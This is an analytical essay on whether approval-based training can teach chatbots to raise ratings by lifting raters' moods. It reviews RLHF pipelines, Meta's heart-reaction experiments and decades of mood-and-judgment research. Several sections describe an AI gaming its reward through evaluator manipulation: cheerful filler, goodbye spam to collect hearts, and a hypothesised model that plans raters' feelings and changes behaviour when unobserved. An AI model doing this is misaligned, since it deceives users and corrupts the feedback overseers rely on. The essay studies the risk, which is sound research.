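# Can trained models learn to shift evaluators' moods to win approval

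## How approval trains a model, and where mood could enter

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's approval. People record which of a model's answers they like, and training makes similar answers more common. But what people like may depend on their mood, and psychologists have studied for decades how a good or bad mood affects judgments of things that did not cause it. If mood also affects ratings of AI answers, a model could in principle win approval by cheering people up, without answering them any better.

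Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The reply opens with a joke, gives some ordinary advice about blotting and cold water, and wishes her a lovely weekend. She could have guessed most of the advice, but the reply cheers her up, so she clicks the thumbs-up. One such click has almost no effect on the model. If a great many people click for the same reason, though, training may make the model better at joking without improving its advice about stains.

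### From a rating to a trained model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They sample several answers to each of many prompts, and people (the raters) judge them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each answer to a prompt one number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably like. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. Engineers call the model being trained at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer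 a probability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same loop for ChatGPT, with rewards that reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

People can't score every answer the policy writes during training, so the reward model scores them instead. It learns only from text and people's verdicts on it. Any feature of the text that tends to accompany good verdicts will therefore raise the score, whatever people's reasons for those verdicts.

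Lambert's book gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One roughly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to get across, and gives the user permission to rest. The advice is nearly the same. Raters would probably prefer the warmer second reply, since Lambert thinks this stage of training is largely about style. If they did, the data would not show whether they found it more useful, liked its manner, or felt calmer after reading it.

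Much of modern training doesn't use approval at all. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones, so a rater's mood can't affect the reward. The concern applies to conversation, advice and companionship, where there is no set of correct answers to check against.

### What counts as approval

An approval signal is any record of what a rater liked that can be used in training. The simplest is a single rating, a judgment of one answer by itself, such as a thumbs-up or a score from one to five. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its reward signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

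In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on comparisons. They often collect them on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and then reduce the grades to a win or loss. AI companies hire paid annotators through data vendors to do much of this work, and the annotators follow detailed written instructions. By Lambert's figures, a fairly small contract costs about half a million dollars and runs for about six weeks.

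*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined annotators' judgements with user signals to train chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as leave a heart or a thumbs-up, or continue chatting within ten minutes. User behaviour was noisy, and the team kept only the thumbs-up and continued-chatting predictions, which it used to select training examples.

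Developers also draw on users' behaviour to test models before release. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier's predictions of user engagement with the results of 27 live experiments on a deployed assistant. Continuing a chat is a weaker sign of approval than a thumbs-up, but mood could plausibly affect either.

Ratings can also come from other models, which cost far less than human raters. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest systems comes from people and how much from models. A model judge does not get tired, but it may have learned its preferences from people who were tired when they gave their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge new comparisons.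 If human raters had left some emotional slant in GPT-4o, it could have passed to Tülu 3 even though those raters never read Tülu 3's output.

### Mood, and four reasons for a high rating

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on feeling and judgment, treats mood as a mild, fairly lasting feeling that is not about any particular thing. An emotion is stronger and has an object, as when people are angry at someone. The review also sorts feelings by their source. In its example, a person is eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity collector holds out a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The person's reaction to Rokia is integral affect, a feeling that is about the thing being judged and caused by it. The good feeling from the sunshine is incidental affect, which comes from something else. Both can influence the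 donation. The good feeling from the sunshine does so through misattribution, which happens when the person mistakes a feeling with one cause for a reaction to something else.

The woman with the jumper fits partly under both headings. The joke was part of the answer, so her good mood seems integral. But a thumbs-up should reflect how well the answer helped with the stain, and her mood is irrelevant to that. The case is clearer in a longer conversation, where a joke in the second reply lifts her mood and she rates the fifth reply higher as a result, though it is on another subject. Both are examples of mood-shifting, which means raising approval by changing how the rater feels without making the answer better.

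An answer may get a high rating simply because it is good. If a user follows a model's advice on removing a stain and the stain comes out, she will be pleased and click thumbs-up. Researchers surveying users would find that happy ones give more thumbs-ups. But the good answer explains both her mood and her rating, and it would deserve the rating even if she felt nothing.

A sycophantic answer may also win approval by telling a reader what she wants to hear, whether it agrees with her, praises her or endorses what she did. A man who reads that his business plan is brilliant may approve because he believes it, even if his mood doesn't change. Some readers also reward a cheerful tone because they like the wording, without feeling any different. Software that counts positive words therefore measures only the tone of the text, not the reader's mood.

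In practice these overlap, since praise cheers people up and a flattering answer may win approval by both routes. But a rater in a better mood should also be kinder to the next answer, even a dull one from a different model on a different subject. A taste for agreement or exclamation marks would not raise that answer's rating, so this kind of spillover would point to mood.

### The four links

For training to turn that thumbs-up into a habit of the model, four things have to happen:

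1. Some feature of the answer changes the rater's mood.
2. The changed mood changes the rating.
3. The rating becomes part of a training signal that favours the feature.
4. Training makes answers with that feature more common.

The first two are questions of psychology, and most of the evidence on them doesn't involve AI. The other two depend heavily on how developers collect and use ratings.

At the third link, the source of the mood matters. A bad commute affects how a rater judges whatever answers come up that morning, and over many raters such accidents mostly cancel out. But when the answer itself causes the mood, the two occur together every time, so the reward model can learn from the effect. Side-by-side comparison may weaken this, because someone who has just read a cheerful answer reads the plainer one in the same improved mood, which may help both. Developers can also intervene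 directly. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that their reward model does not learn to rely on either.

The fourth link raises the question of which replies get credit for a good rating. Nie and colleagues hold the earlier conversation fixed and train only the last reply. In a set-up like that, training rewards a joke in the second reply only for improving that reply's rating, not for any goodwill it carries into the fifth.

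The closest existing work to this chain is Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's paper, which traces how a rater's state could affect the labels, then the reward model, and then the policy. They propose that annotators under long strain may come to favour replies that offer instant acknowledgment and unconditional validation. If many annotators work under similar strain, this bias would not average out, because it pushes their choices in the same direction. They distinguish it from sycophancy because the reply need not endorse anything the user believes. The idea remains a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

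Their mechanism also differs from mood-shifting in what causes the evaluator's state. The strain comes from the job, and the model's answers need not contribute to it. In mood-shifting, the answer produces the state that gets it a better rating. A policy that drifts towards such answers therefore produces more of that state, and the effect could reinforce itself.

### Three strengths of the claim

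The claim that a model learned to shift raters' moods can mean different things, and readers can easily take evidence for a modest version as evidence for an alarming one.

In the weakest version, training makes mood-lifting features more common because answers that have them get better ratings, and nothing in the model represents the rater. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much selection alone can change a model's replies. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart, called a Love reaction, on about one in a thousand messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained policies with different weights on its score. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher. The replies became more cheerful, with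 more exclamation marks.

The replies also included more goodbyes. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which in one conversation repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The word's correlation with hearts was enough for training to make it more common, even though it is hard to see how these goodbyes would lift anyone's mood.

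Han and colleagues measured reactions and tone but not mood, so their result shows approval training spreading a cheerful manner (the last two links) and leaves the first two open. To establish the selection claim for mood, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in approval training and find more mood-lifting features in the trained one. They would also need to measure readers' moods before and after reading, and show mediation, meaning that the features raise ratings by changing readers' moods.

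A stronger claim is that the model behaves differently with raters who are easier to sway. If so, the same question should get a more mood-lifting answer when the conversation suggests, for instance, a casual user with a thumbs-up button than when it suggests an annotator with a checklist, and the gap should widen with approval training. This is hard to test because people who seem easy to sway often need a different answer. Warmth towards a grieving user, for example, may just be a good response. In the Meta tests, the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but a difference between kinds of conversation doesn't show that the model could tell one rater from another.

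The strongest claim is that the model plans its answers by predicting how its words will make the rater feel and choosing them because that feeling will bring a better rating. Such a model should stop being cheerful when it learns that an automatic check, rather than a person, will score it. It should also find new ways to please when the old ones stop working, including ways that training never rewarded. Researchers might also find the aim in its written reasoning or internal activity, but they would then have to show that removing it changes the answers. Cheerful output alone, in any quantity, could not establish that the model plans. The goodbyes look like a deliberate attempt to collect hearts, but ordinary selection is enough to explain them.

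## Why a passing mood can colour an unrelated judgment

Feelings-as-information theory is the best-known explanation of how a mood can affect an unrelated judgment. The social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore based it on experiments they ran at the University of Illinois in 1980 and 1981, after Schwarz noticed that his own life seemed much better when the sun was out.

### From a feeling to a verdict

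Suppose a pollster phones a man and asks how satisfied he is with his life. To answer thoroughly, he would have to review his job, health, marriage and money, and decide how much each should count. Few people do that on the phone. According to *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010), they ask themselves how they feel about it instead. This shortcut is usually sensible. If the man feels dread whenever he thinks about his job, the dread is good evidence about the job.

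But Schwarz and Clore (2007), in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*, point out that people can't easily separate their reaction to a thing from the feelings they already had when it came up. If the man slept badly, his low spirits will seem to be about his life, because he is thinking about his life. People treat a feeling as relevant to whatever has their attention unless they have some reason to doubt it, and doubting takes effort. Schwarz thinks this is why moods have more influence on people in a hurry, who have less chance to wonder where a feeling came from.

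Moods are also easier to misread than emotions. A woman who is furious with her landlord knows why. By the evening her anger may have faded into general irritability, which is more likely to affect her opinion of a restaurant.

Rating an AI answer seems to invite the same shortcut. A good answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and clear, but a user with a thumbs-up button isn't told how to weigh those qualities. After reading a long reply, she can answer "Did I like that?" much more easily than "Was that right?", and the easier question is close to asking how she feels.

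### The odd room and the weather calls

Schwarz and Clore published their two experiments in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The first took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room once used for hearing experiments on monkeys. In *Mood as Information*, a retrospective written twenty years later, they recall choosing it because students might believe it could cause all kinds of feelings. They told some of their 61 undergraduates that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that it made people feel elated, and told the rest nothing.

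The students thought they were there for a test of memory for sounds. To fill the waiting time, most of them described a happy or a sad event from their own lives in detail, which put them in the matching mood. Then they said how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. These were the average answers, on a scale where 11 meant very satisfied:

| Event described | Told the room makes people tense | Told nothing | Told the room makes people elated |
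|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| None (control group) | – | 8.9 | – |

Among students who heard nothing about the room, those who had described a sad event rated their lives about three points lower than those who had described a happy one. But sad students who could blame the room for their mood rated their lives 8.6, almost the same as the control group. Sad students who believed the room should have cheered them up gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.4, perhaps because they took feeling bad in spite of the room as stronger evidence about their lives. However, each group had only about nine students, and the difference between 4.4 and the 5.7 average for sad students who heard nothing about the room is not statistically reliable.

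The second experiment used the weather. On sunny or rainy days, interviewers pretending to call from out of town phoned 84 people from the student directory and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They first asked some people in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" and told others that the study was about weather and mood. The rest heard no mention of the weather, and in that group people were less satisfied on rainy days, by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale according to Simonsohn (2015) in *Rain & Happiness*. When the interviewer brought up the weather, the people called on rainy days were about as satisfied as everyone else. Much larger surveys have since found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, though Simonsohn adds that this doesn't make the underlying theory wrong.

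A casual question about the weather could change what people thought their gloom was about. Once they had connected it with the rain, they no longer took it as evidence about their lives. If the gloom had changed their whole outlook, by making them remember their failures or expect the worst, the question should have left that outlook in place. Schwarz and Clore also measured mood at the end of each experiment, and it tracked life satisfaction more closely among people who had no outside cause to blame. The same feeling apparently counted for less when people knew of another source for it.

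People who had just heard about the room or the rain may instead have guessed that it was lowering their answers and deliberately raised them. Schwarz thinks people who make such adjustments usually overcorrect, whereas these students' answers were close to the control group's. In groups this small, however, an adjustment of about the right size would look the same.

The happy row of the table matters most for AI ratings, but happy students who heard nothing about the room were no more satisfied than the control group. Simonsohn notices the same pattern in the weather study, where rain lowered people's answers and sun didn't raise them. Both experiments are evidence that a bad mood lowers a judgment, but not that a good mood raises one. Good and bad moods need not have equal and opposite effects, which is why *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* recommends comparing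 any mood with a neutral one. Schwarz reports that in the wider literature, judgments made in a neutral mood generally fall between the happy and sad ones, so a good mood probably does raise judgments somewhat. But a model that cheered up its raters might gain most from those who started in a bad mood.

Naming an outside cause for people's moods changed the answers of those in bad moods but not of those in good ones. Schwarz and Clore first supposed that people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones, and Schwarz later suggested that bad moods make people more analytical. A simpler possibility is that the good moods had hardly raised the answers, so there was little effect to remove.

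### Memory, and Forgas's compromise

An older explanation of mood effects is based on memory. In the psychologist Gordon Bower's 1981 model, memory is a network that links each emotion to events and ideas of the same kind. A good mood activates the pleasant ones, so a cheerful person asked about his life thinks of last summer's holiday before he thinks of his debts. On this account, a cheerful rater would read an ambiguous sentence charitably and remember occasions when similar advice had worked. She would be judging from more favourable evidence, rather than mistaking her mood for a reaction to the advice.

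Schwarz and Clore designed the first experiment to favour this explanation, since the students had just recalled a happy or sad event in detail. Yet the sad memories made little difference to the students who blamed the room. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found another difficulty in 1983. People who had read about cancer gave higher estimates of the risk of cancer, as one would expect if the reading had brought illness to mind. But their estimates for accidents and divorce rose just as much, which fits a general feeling of unease better than memories of illness. Clore and his colleagues added in a 1999 review that most of the apparent effects of mood on memory might come from the ideas used to induce the mood, and not from the mood itself.

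Joseph Forgas's 1995 affect infusion model allows for both explanations. Forgas proposed that people who judge quickly use their mood as a shortcut, while people who think at length about something complicated base their judgment on associations coloured by their mood. Mood matters little when people retrieve an opinion they already hold or pursue a definite goal.

The accounts differ over who is most at risk. If raters only misread their feelings, those who choose within a few seconds are most at risk, and more time should help. If Forgas is right, a conscientious annotator who spends twenty minutes on two long and unusual essays could be influenced too, because her mood can affect each interpretation she makes. The finding about time pressure favours Schwarz and Clore, but it doesn't rule out that mood also influences slower judgments in the way Forgas describes.

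### Do cheerful people check less?

Besides making a rater kinder, a good mood might make her worse at finding mistakes. In 1990 Herbert Bless, Schwarz and two colleagues put people in happy or sad moods and gave them either strong or weak arguments. In this and later studies, sad people accepted the strong arguments and rejected the weak ones, while happy people found both moderately persuasive. The researchers had expected the sad people to be too preoccupied to follow the reasoning.

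If raters behave in the same way, cheerful ones would rate poor answers too highly and perhaps excellent ones not highly enough. The ratings would then contain less information about quality, whether or not their average changed. Robert Sinclair found in 1988 that sad people were less prone to the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence the judgment of all the others. A cheerful rater might therefore give an answer a higher score for accuracy because its tone is friendly.

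Schwarz proposes that moods act as a rough signal about the situation. People tend to feel bad when something is wrong, and then it helps to look at details. When they feel good, they can rely on habit and general knowledge. In a 1996 experiment, people listened to a story about a visit to a restaurant while doing a separate concentration test. Happy listeners later "remembered" typical restaurant events that the story hadn't mentioned, because they had filled the gaps with their general knowledge of restaurants. Yet they did better than sad listeners on the concentration test, which suggests they could attend to detail when the task required it.

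A happy rater may also decide sooner that she has done enough. Leonard Martin and colleagues asked people in different moods to list birds. Happy people stopped early if the question was whether they were satisfied with what they had done, because they took their good mood as a yes, but they carried on longer if the question was whether they were enjoying the task. An annotator wondering whether she has checked an answer enough is asking the first kind of question.

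Schwarz calls the persuasion result frequently replicated, but the main review he cites is one he co-wrote in 1991, long before large preregistered replications became common in psychology. The effect also disappears when experimenters tell people to pay attention to the arguments, and happy people stop relying on stereotypes when they are held accountable for their judgments. Gasper and Spencer (2018), in *Affective Ingredients*, describe the effects of feelings on mental shortcuts and stereotyping as complex. On one newer account, a good mood encourages whatever way of thinking a person is already using, careful or careless. A good mood would then be harmless, or even useful, in an annotator working down a checklist. None of these experiments had people checking AI answers for errors, so the extra carelessness is a reasonable worry about casual users and a weaker one about trained annotators.

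### When a mood should matter less

A mood should influence a judgment less when people know where the mood came from. Kim, Park and Schwarz (2010), in *Will This Trip Really Be Exciting?*, asked 139 students to write about an exciting or a peaceful event in their lives, and then to rate an advertisement that presented a trip to Japan as either adventurous or serene. On a nine-point scale, excited students gave the adventurous trip 6.46 and peaceful students gave it 5.09. The serene trip got 5.35 from excited students and 6.75 from peaceful ones. But just before giving their ratings, half the students read a warning that the writing task might have affected their feelings. Among them, neither difference was statistically reliable.

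Both feelings in this experiment were pleasant, so people can apparently discount good feelings as well as bad ones. But the warning also asked students to judge impartially, which may explain part of the effect. If the results also hold for AI answers, a good feeling helps most when it suits what the person wanted, so a lively reply may please someone planning a party and annoy someone trying to get to sleep.

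Awareness may do less to protect a rater whose mood came from the answer itself. The students could dismiss their excitement because it had nothing to do with Japan, but the woman who asked about the wine stain may know that the joke cheered her up and count that in the answer's favour. Awareness should help more in a long conversation, if she realises she is still smiling about something from three replies ago. It doesn't help everyone, though. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a study in which chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood even after the experimenters pointed out its source.

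Clear criteria should also reduce mood's influence. Michel Pham found in 1998 that mood had more influence when people considered whether an activity would be fun than when they considered whether it would be useful. A year later, Pham and Rajagopal Raghunathan found that mood also had more influence on decisions people made for themselves than on those they made for others. Mood should therefore affect a user giving a thumbs-up after a pleasant chat more than a paid annotator deciding whether an answer would help someone else fix a spreadsheet.

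Expertise has a similar effect, presumably because experts have better evidence to rely on than their feelings. A chemist can see whether an explanation of a reaction is right, but is in much the same position as anyone else when rating marriage advice. People often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know much about it.

Mood should also matter less the more specific the question is. *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life*, a 1987 paper by Schwarz and three colleagues, tested this in two small studies, one of them a telephone survey of 55 men after televised matches of the 1982 World Cup. Mood affected how satisfied people were with life in general, but they judged particular parts of life by what they knew about them. A newer study, *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, successfully put people in good and bad moods and then asked about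 their work, health and personality. The moods made little or no difference to their answers. Job satisfaction was among the possible exceptions, and it is an overall attitude, like the one a thumbs-up records. An annotator checking whether the dates in an answer are correct should therefore be harder to sway than one scoring the answer out of five.

Västfjäll and colleagues argue that a background mood matters most when the thing being judged stirs little feeling. In their study of charitable giving, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood to an unidentified victim, but not to a named individual shown in a photograph. An answer that solves the problem, or is insultingly wrong, will probably get the rating it deserves whatever the rater's mood. Mood can affect ratings more for the many answers that are merely adequate.

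### When a good mood lowers the rating

Sometimes the effect is reversed. In the other study in the 1987 paper, 22 students sat in either a very pleasant or a very unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives, as expected, but less satisfied with their own housing. The pleasant room had improved their mood, but it also made their housing seem worse by comparison, just as the unpleasant room made even a modest dormitory seem luxurious.

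Raters who see two answers side by side are making this kind of comparison. A charming first answer may put the rater in a good mood that helps the second, but it also sets a standard of charm that a plain second answer fails to meet. If the contrast is stronger than the mood, side-by-side comparison would increase the charming answer's advantage. This bias wouldn't be mood-shifting, because the plain answer would lose by comparison even if the rater felt nothing. Contrast also makes the spillover test, which predicts that a cheered-up rater will be kinder to the next answer, harder to interpret. If the next answer gets the usual rating, mood may have had no effect, or the two effects may have cancelled out.

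A good mood can also lower the rating of an answer that was meant to produce a different mood. Martin and colleagues found that happy readers rated a sad story lower than sad readers did, presumably because a sad story has failed if it leaves the reader happy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a funeral speech may well click thumbs-down if the speech amuses her.

Finally, people who suspect that a feeling is misleading them may correct for it too much. Schwarz gives the example of an interviewer in a foul mood who blames all of it on an earlier event, and so judges the candidate too favourably. Kim and colleagues' warned students may have overcorrected too. The excited ones rated the serene trip 6.60 and the peaceful ones rated it 5.72, the reverse of the usual pattern, though the gap could be due to chance. Schwarz expects overcorrection mainly when people have little other information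 to use. The students judging their own lives had plenty once they had set the feeling aside. A rater who can't check an answer's facts has much less, so if she notices that its jokes are swaying her, she may lower its score by more than they had raised it.

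## How large the effect of mood on ratings is

Psychologists often state the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within the groups. If raters in a good mood give an answer 7.2 out of ten on average, raters in a bad mood give it 7.0, and the standard deviation is two points, then d is 0.1. If half of the raters in a bad mood would click thumbs-up, about 54 per cent of those in a good mood would do so at a d of 0.1, and 84 per cent at a d of 1.

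The early experiments found large effects. In Schwarz and Clore's weather study, ratings on sunny and rainy days differed by 1.7 points, a d of about 1. An effect that large is hard to believe, since Simonsohn notes that people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it differ by about 1.5 points on the same scale.

### Small experiments, large effects

Effects of this size were normal in the field. According to Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, the early experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per group and typically found a d between 1 and 2.5. Lucas finds such figures implausible. A mood induction is a procedure that puts people in a good or bad mood, such as writing about a sad event. It should affect the judgment only through mood, so its effect on the judgment should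 be smaller than its effect on mood. *The Manipulation of Affect* (Joseph et al., 2020), which combined 874 samples totaling 53,509 people, found that inductions change people's feelings by 1.32 on average. A d of 2.5 would mean that people's opinion of their whole lives moved almost twice as far as their mood.

Luck and selective publication are a likelier explanation. With 11 people in each group, a difference needs a d of about 0.9 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15, only about one experiment in twenty-five would reach significance, and it would overstate the effect at least sixfold. Journals used to publish few of the other twenty-four. Lucas adds that researchers with very similar designs analysed their data differently and emphasised different comparisons, which made chance findings more likely.

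In 2017 Stevie Yap, Lucas and colleagues published nine new tests of whether mood affects life satisfaction, with 118 to 401 people in each and 2,046 in all. Most found no significant effect. The average effect size (d) was around 0.15, less than a tenth of the average in the original work.

### What a null result rules out

A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations between two equally sized groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. With n people per group, the measured d has a standard error of about √(2/n). The true d must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84 to reach it 80 per cent of the time. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8²/d², or roughly 16/d².

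| True effect (d) | People needed per group | People needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.28 | about 200 | about 400 |
| 0.15 | about 700 | about 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The largest of the nine replications, with 401 people, could reliably detect a d of about 0.28 or more, and the smallest could reliably detect only a d of about 0.5 or more. Each was big enough to have found the original effects easily, so each is strong evidence against them. But none provides much evidence about an effect of 0.15, because most studies of that size would miss it even if it were real.

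The nine studies are more informative together. If all 2,046 people had been split evenly between two moods, an average d of 0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.09, giving a range from 0.06 to 0.24. This rough calculation ignores differences between the studies, but it suggests a small effect rather than none.

Life satisfaction may also be a poor stand-in for a rating of an AI answer. Most people have some settled idea of how their lives are going, which on Forgas's account leaves little room for mood to affect their answer. Michael Eid and Ed Diener (2004) measured people's moods and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months and found that moods varied considerably while life satisfaction hardly changed. A reader has no stored opinion of a reply she has never seen, so mood might affect her rating more.

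Lucas does accept one sizeable effect of context from a large sample. Angus Deaton (2012) found in Gallup's surveys of Americans that asking about politics first moderately lowered the life satisfaction people reported. Adding one question that turned people's attention back to their own lives removed the effect. Nobody has established that mood caused the effect. If it did, an annotator might lose much of a carried-over feeling by starting the next task.

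### Rain and heat

Surveys that record the weather include far more people than any laboratory study. Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) matched answers from almost a million Americans to the day's weather and found no systematic effect on life satisfaction. Simonsohn adds that they also found no effect when they looked separately at days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or unlike the days just before. He describes the effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as basically zero.

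Economists have interpreted some of the same data slightly differently. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad's *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction* (2017) treats the Australian result as a real but tiny effect, with an unusually sunny day adding 0.012 points on an eleven-point scale. Their own analysis of two Canadian health surveys found that an unusually wet day lowers life satisfaction by about 0.01 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was 0.7, so d is about 0.014, and an experimenter would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. The two interpretations hardly differ in practice, and under both the effect is far smaller than 1.7 points.

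But these figures are weak evidence of how strongly mood affects judgment, because weather has so little effect on mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, describes a study of social media in which negative posts rose by only 1 per cent on rainy days, and knows of no large study with a much bigger effect. As a graduate student, he looked for effects of weather on the moods of thousands of people and found none. If rain lowers mood by a twentieth of a standard deviation, it can't lower life satisfaction by more than that, even if people judge their lives entirely by their mood. The surveys cast doubt on the weather study, but a mood strong enough to notice could still have a moderate effect on ratings.

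Heat may be a better test. The review *How weather conditions affect well-being* describes an analysis of 1.85 million Gallup responses in which people reported less joy and more stress and anger on days above 21°C. *The temperature effect on perceived income* (Sun, Xiang and Jiang, 2024) used a long-running Chinese survey to test whether heat also changes what people say about the past. On days hotter than the rest of the week, people reported earning less in the previous year. The difference between a typical hot day and a typical cool one was 581 yuan, about 5 per cent of the average income. The temperature on the day before or after the interview made no difference, so a real fall in earnings is unlikely to explain the result.

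Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to mood because it was larger among women, people in worse health and people in the countryside, whose moods also worsened more in the heat. They also found that heat did not make people leave more questions blank. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since someone who is hot and wants the interviewer to leave may answer every question and still forget to mention a small second income. If they are right, mood can affect even factual reports, at least when people have to search their memories. The same might happen to an annotator trying to recall whether a claim is true.

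### Disgust, happiness and generosity

Research on disgust and moral judgment went through a similar correction. Many psychologists had reported that people condemn wrongdoing more harshly when something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, disgusts them. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an effect of d = 0.11. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often, reduced the effect to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

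Disgust affected moral judgment most when it came from tastes and smells, so one of the best-known taste experiments makes a fair test. In the original, 57 people had a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and then judged how wrong various acts were. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when several laboratories repeated it. Every laboratory found a smaller effect than the original, and none could rule out an effect of zero. In the combined data, people who had the bitter drink were somewhat harsher than those who had the neutral one, but not harsher than those who had the sweet one, which is hard to explain by disgust. Disgust is a brief, specific emotion rather than a mood, but it seems more relevant to wrongdoing than a good mood is to the quality of a spreadsheet formula. Its weak effect here is therefore some reason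 to doubt that mood changes such ratings much.

Yu, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2021) ran a larger set of experiments on happiness, reported in *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization*. They tried to cheer up people in the United States, Poland and the Netherlands, then asked about their political opponents. Across five experiments with 5,831 people, happiness didn't make people like their opponents more. In the last two, neither anger nor anxiety made people like their opponents less. Yu and colleagues also tested whether happy people are easier to fool, by showing them a faked video of Donald Trump talking about climate change. Happy people were no more likely to think it was real. This is evidence against the idea that a good mood makes people careless, although viewers may have been suspicious because a notorious politician was saying something out of character.

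Yu and colleagues' results may be due to weak mood inductions or small samples, though they don't think so. In the first two experiments, writing about a happy event or answering questions about favourite things hardly changed how people felt, and only photographs of kittens and the like had a measurable effect. In the third, the photographs and the writing task raised happiness by a d of about 0.3. If a third of that had carried over to political judgments, the effect would have been 0.1, but comparing groups of about 200 with 641 controls could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 or more. In the last two experiments, assistants judged people's emotions from what they had written, which shows that people followed the instruction to write about something happy, but not necessarily that they felt happy.

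People's opinions of their political opponents are also unusually hard to change. Yu and colleagues suggest that asking about opponents provokes enough hostility to overwhelm a mild good mood. Few users feel that strongly about an AI's advice on everyday tasks such as laundry, so mood may affect their ratings more.

In some settings a good mood even makes people less kind. *Emotions in Intergroup Contact* describes early experiments in which happy people were often more biased against other groups than sad people were, perhaps because they relied more on stereotypes. Studies of helping give inconsistent results, a problem addressed by the meta-analysis *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Fan and Cheng (2026), in *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior*, combined 41 studies with 10,173 people and found that sadness is associated with slightly more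 help for others (r = 0.13, equivalent to a d of about 0.26). Sad people may help because it makes them feel better, but that motive hardly applies to rating an AI's reply.

The effect of mood on ratings may depend on the specific emotion as well as on whether it is pleasant. A meta-analysis of 28 experiments on risky choices, *the influence of incidental emotions on decision making*, found that emotions had different effects even when they were equally pleasant or unpleasant. So relief after a calming answer might not raise ratings by the same amount as amusement after a funny one, and an average over all pleasant emotions could hide the difference.

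### Rating something new

Fewer experiments have asked people in different moods to rate things they have no prior opinion of, which is closer to what AI raters do. In a recent one, *Bad Beauty* (Duer, Weiler and Jacobsen, 2026), 501 German speakers rated the beauty of 25 photographs of pollution on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, they spent at least three minutes reading one of three texts: a collection of funny mistakes from children's essays, a description of two executions by electric chair, or a text about the history of astronomy.

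People who had read the funny text rated the photographs higher than people who had read about the executions, with a d of 0.25. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.04 to 0.46, and the overall comparison of all three moods was only marginally significant. Each photograph also had a caption. Captions that described the environmental damage in the photograph, which half the participants saw, lowered the ratings by a d of 0.5. A feeling about the picture itself thus had about twice the effect of a feeling left over from an unrelated text, although these captions also gave people a reason to like the picture less.

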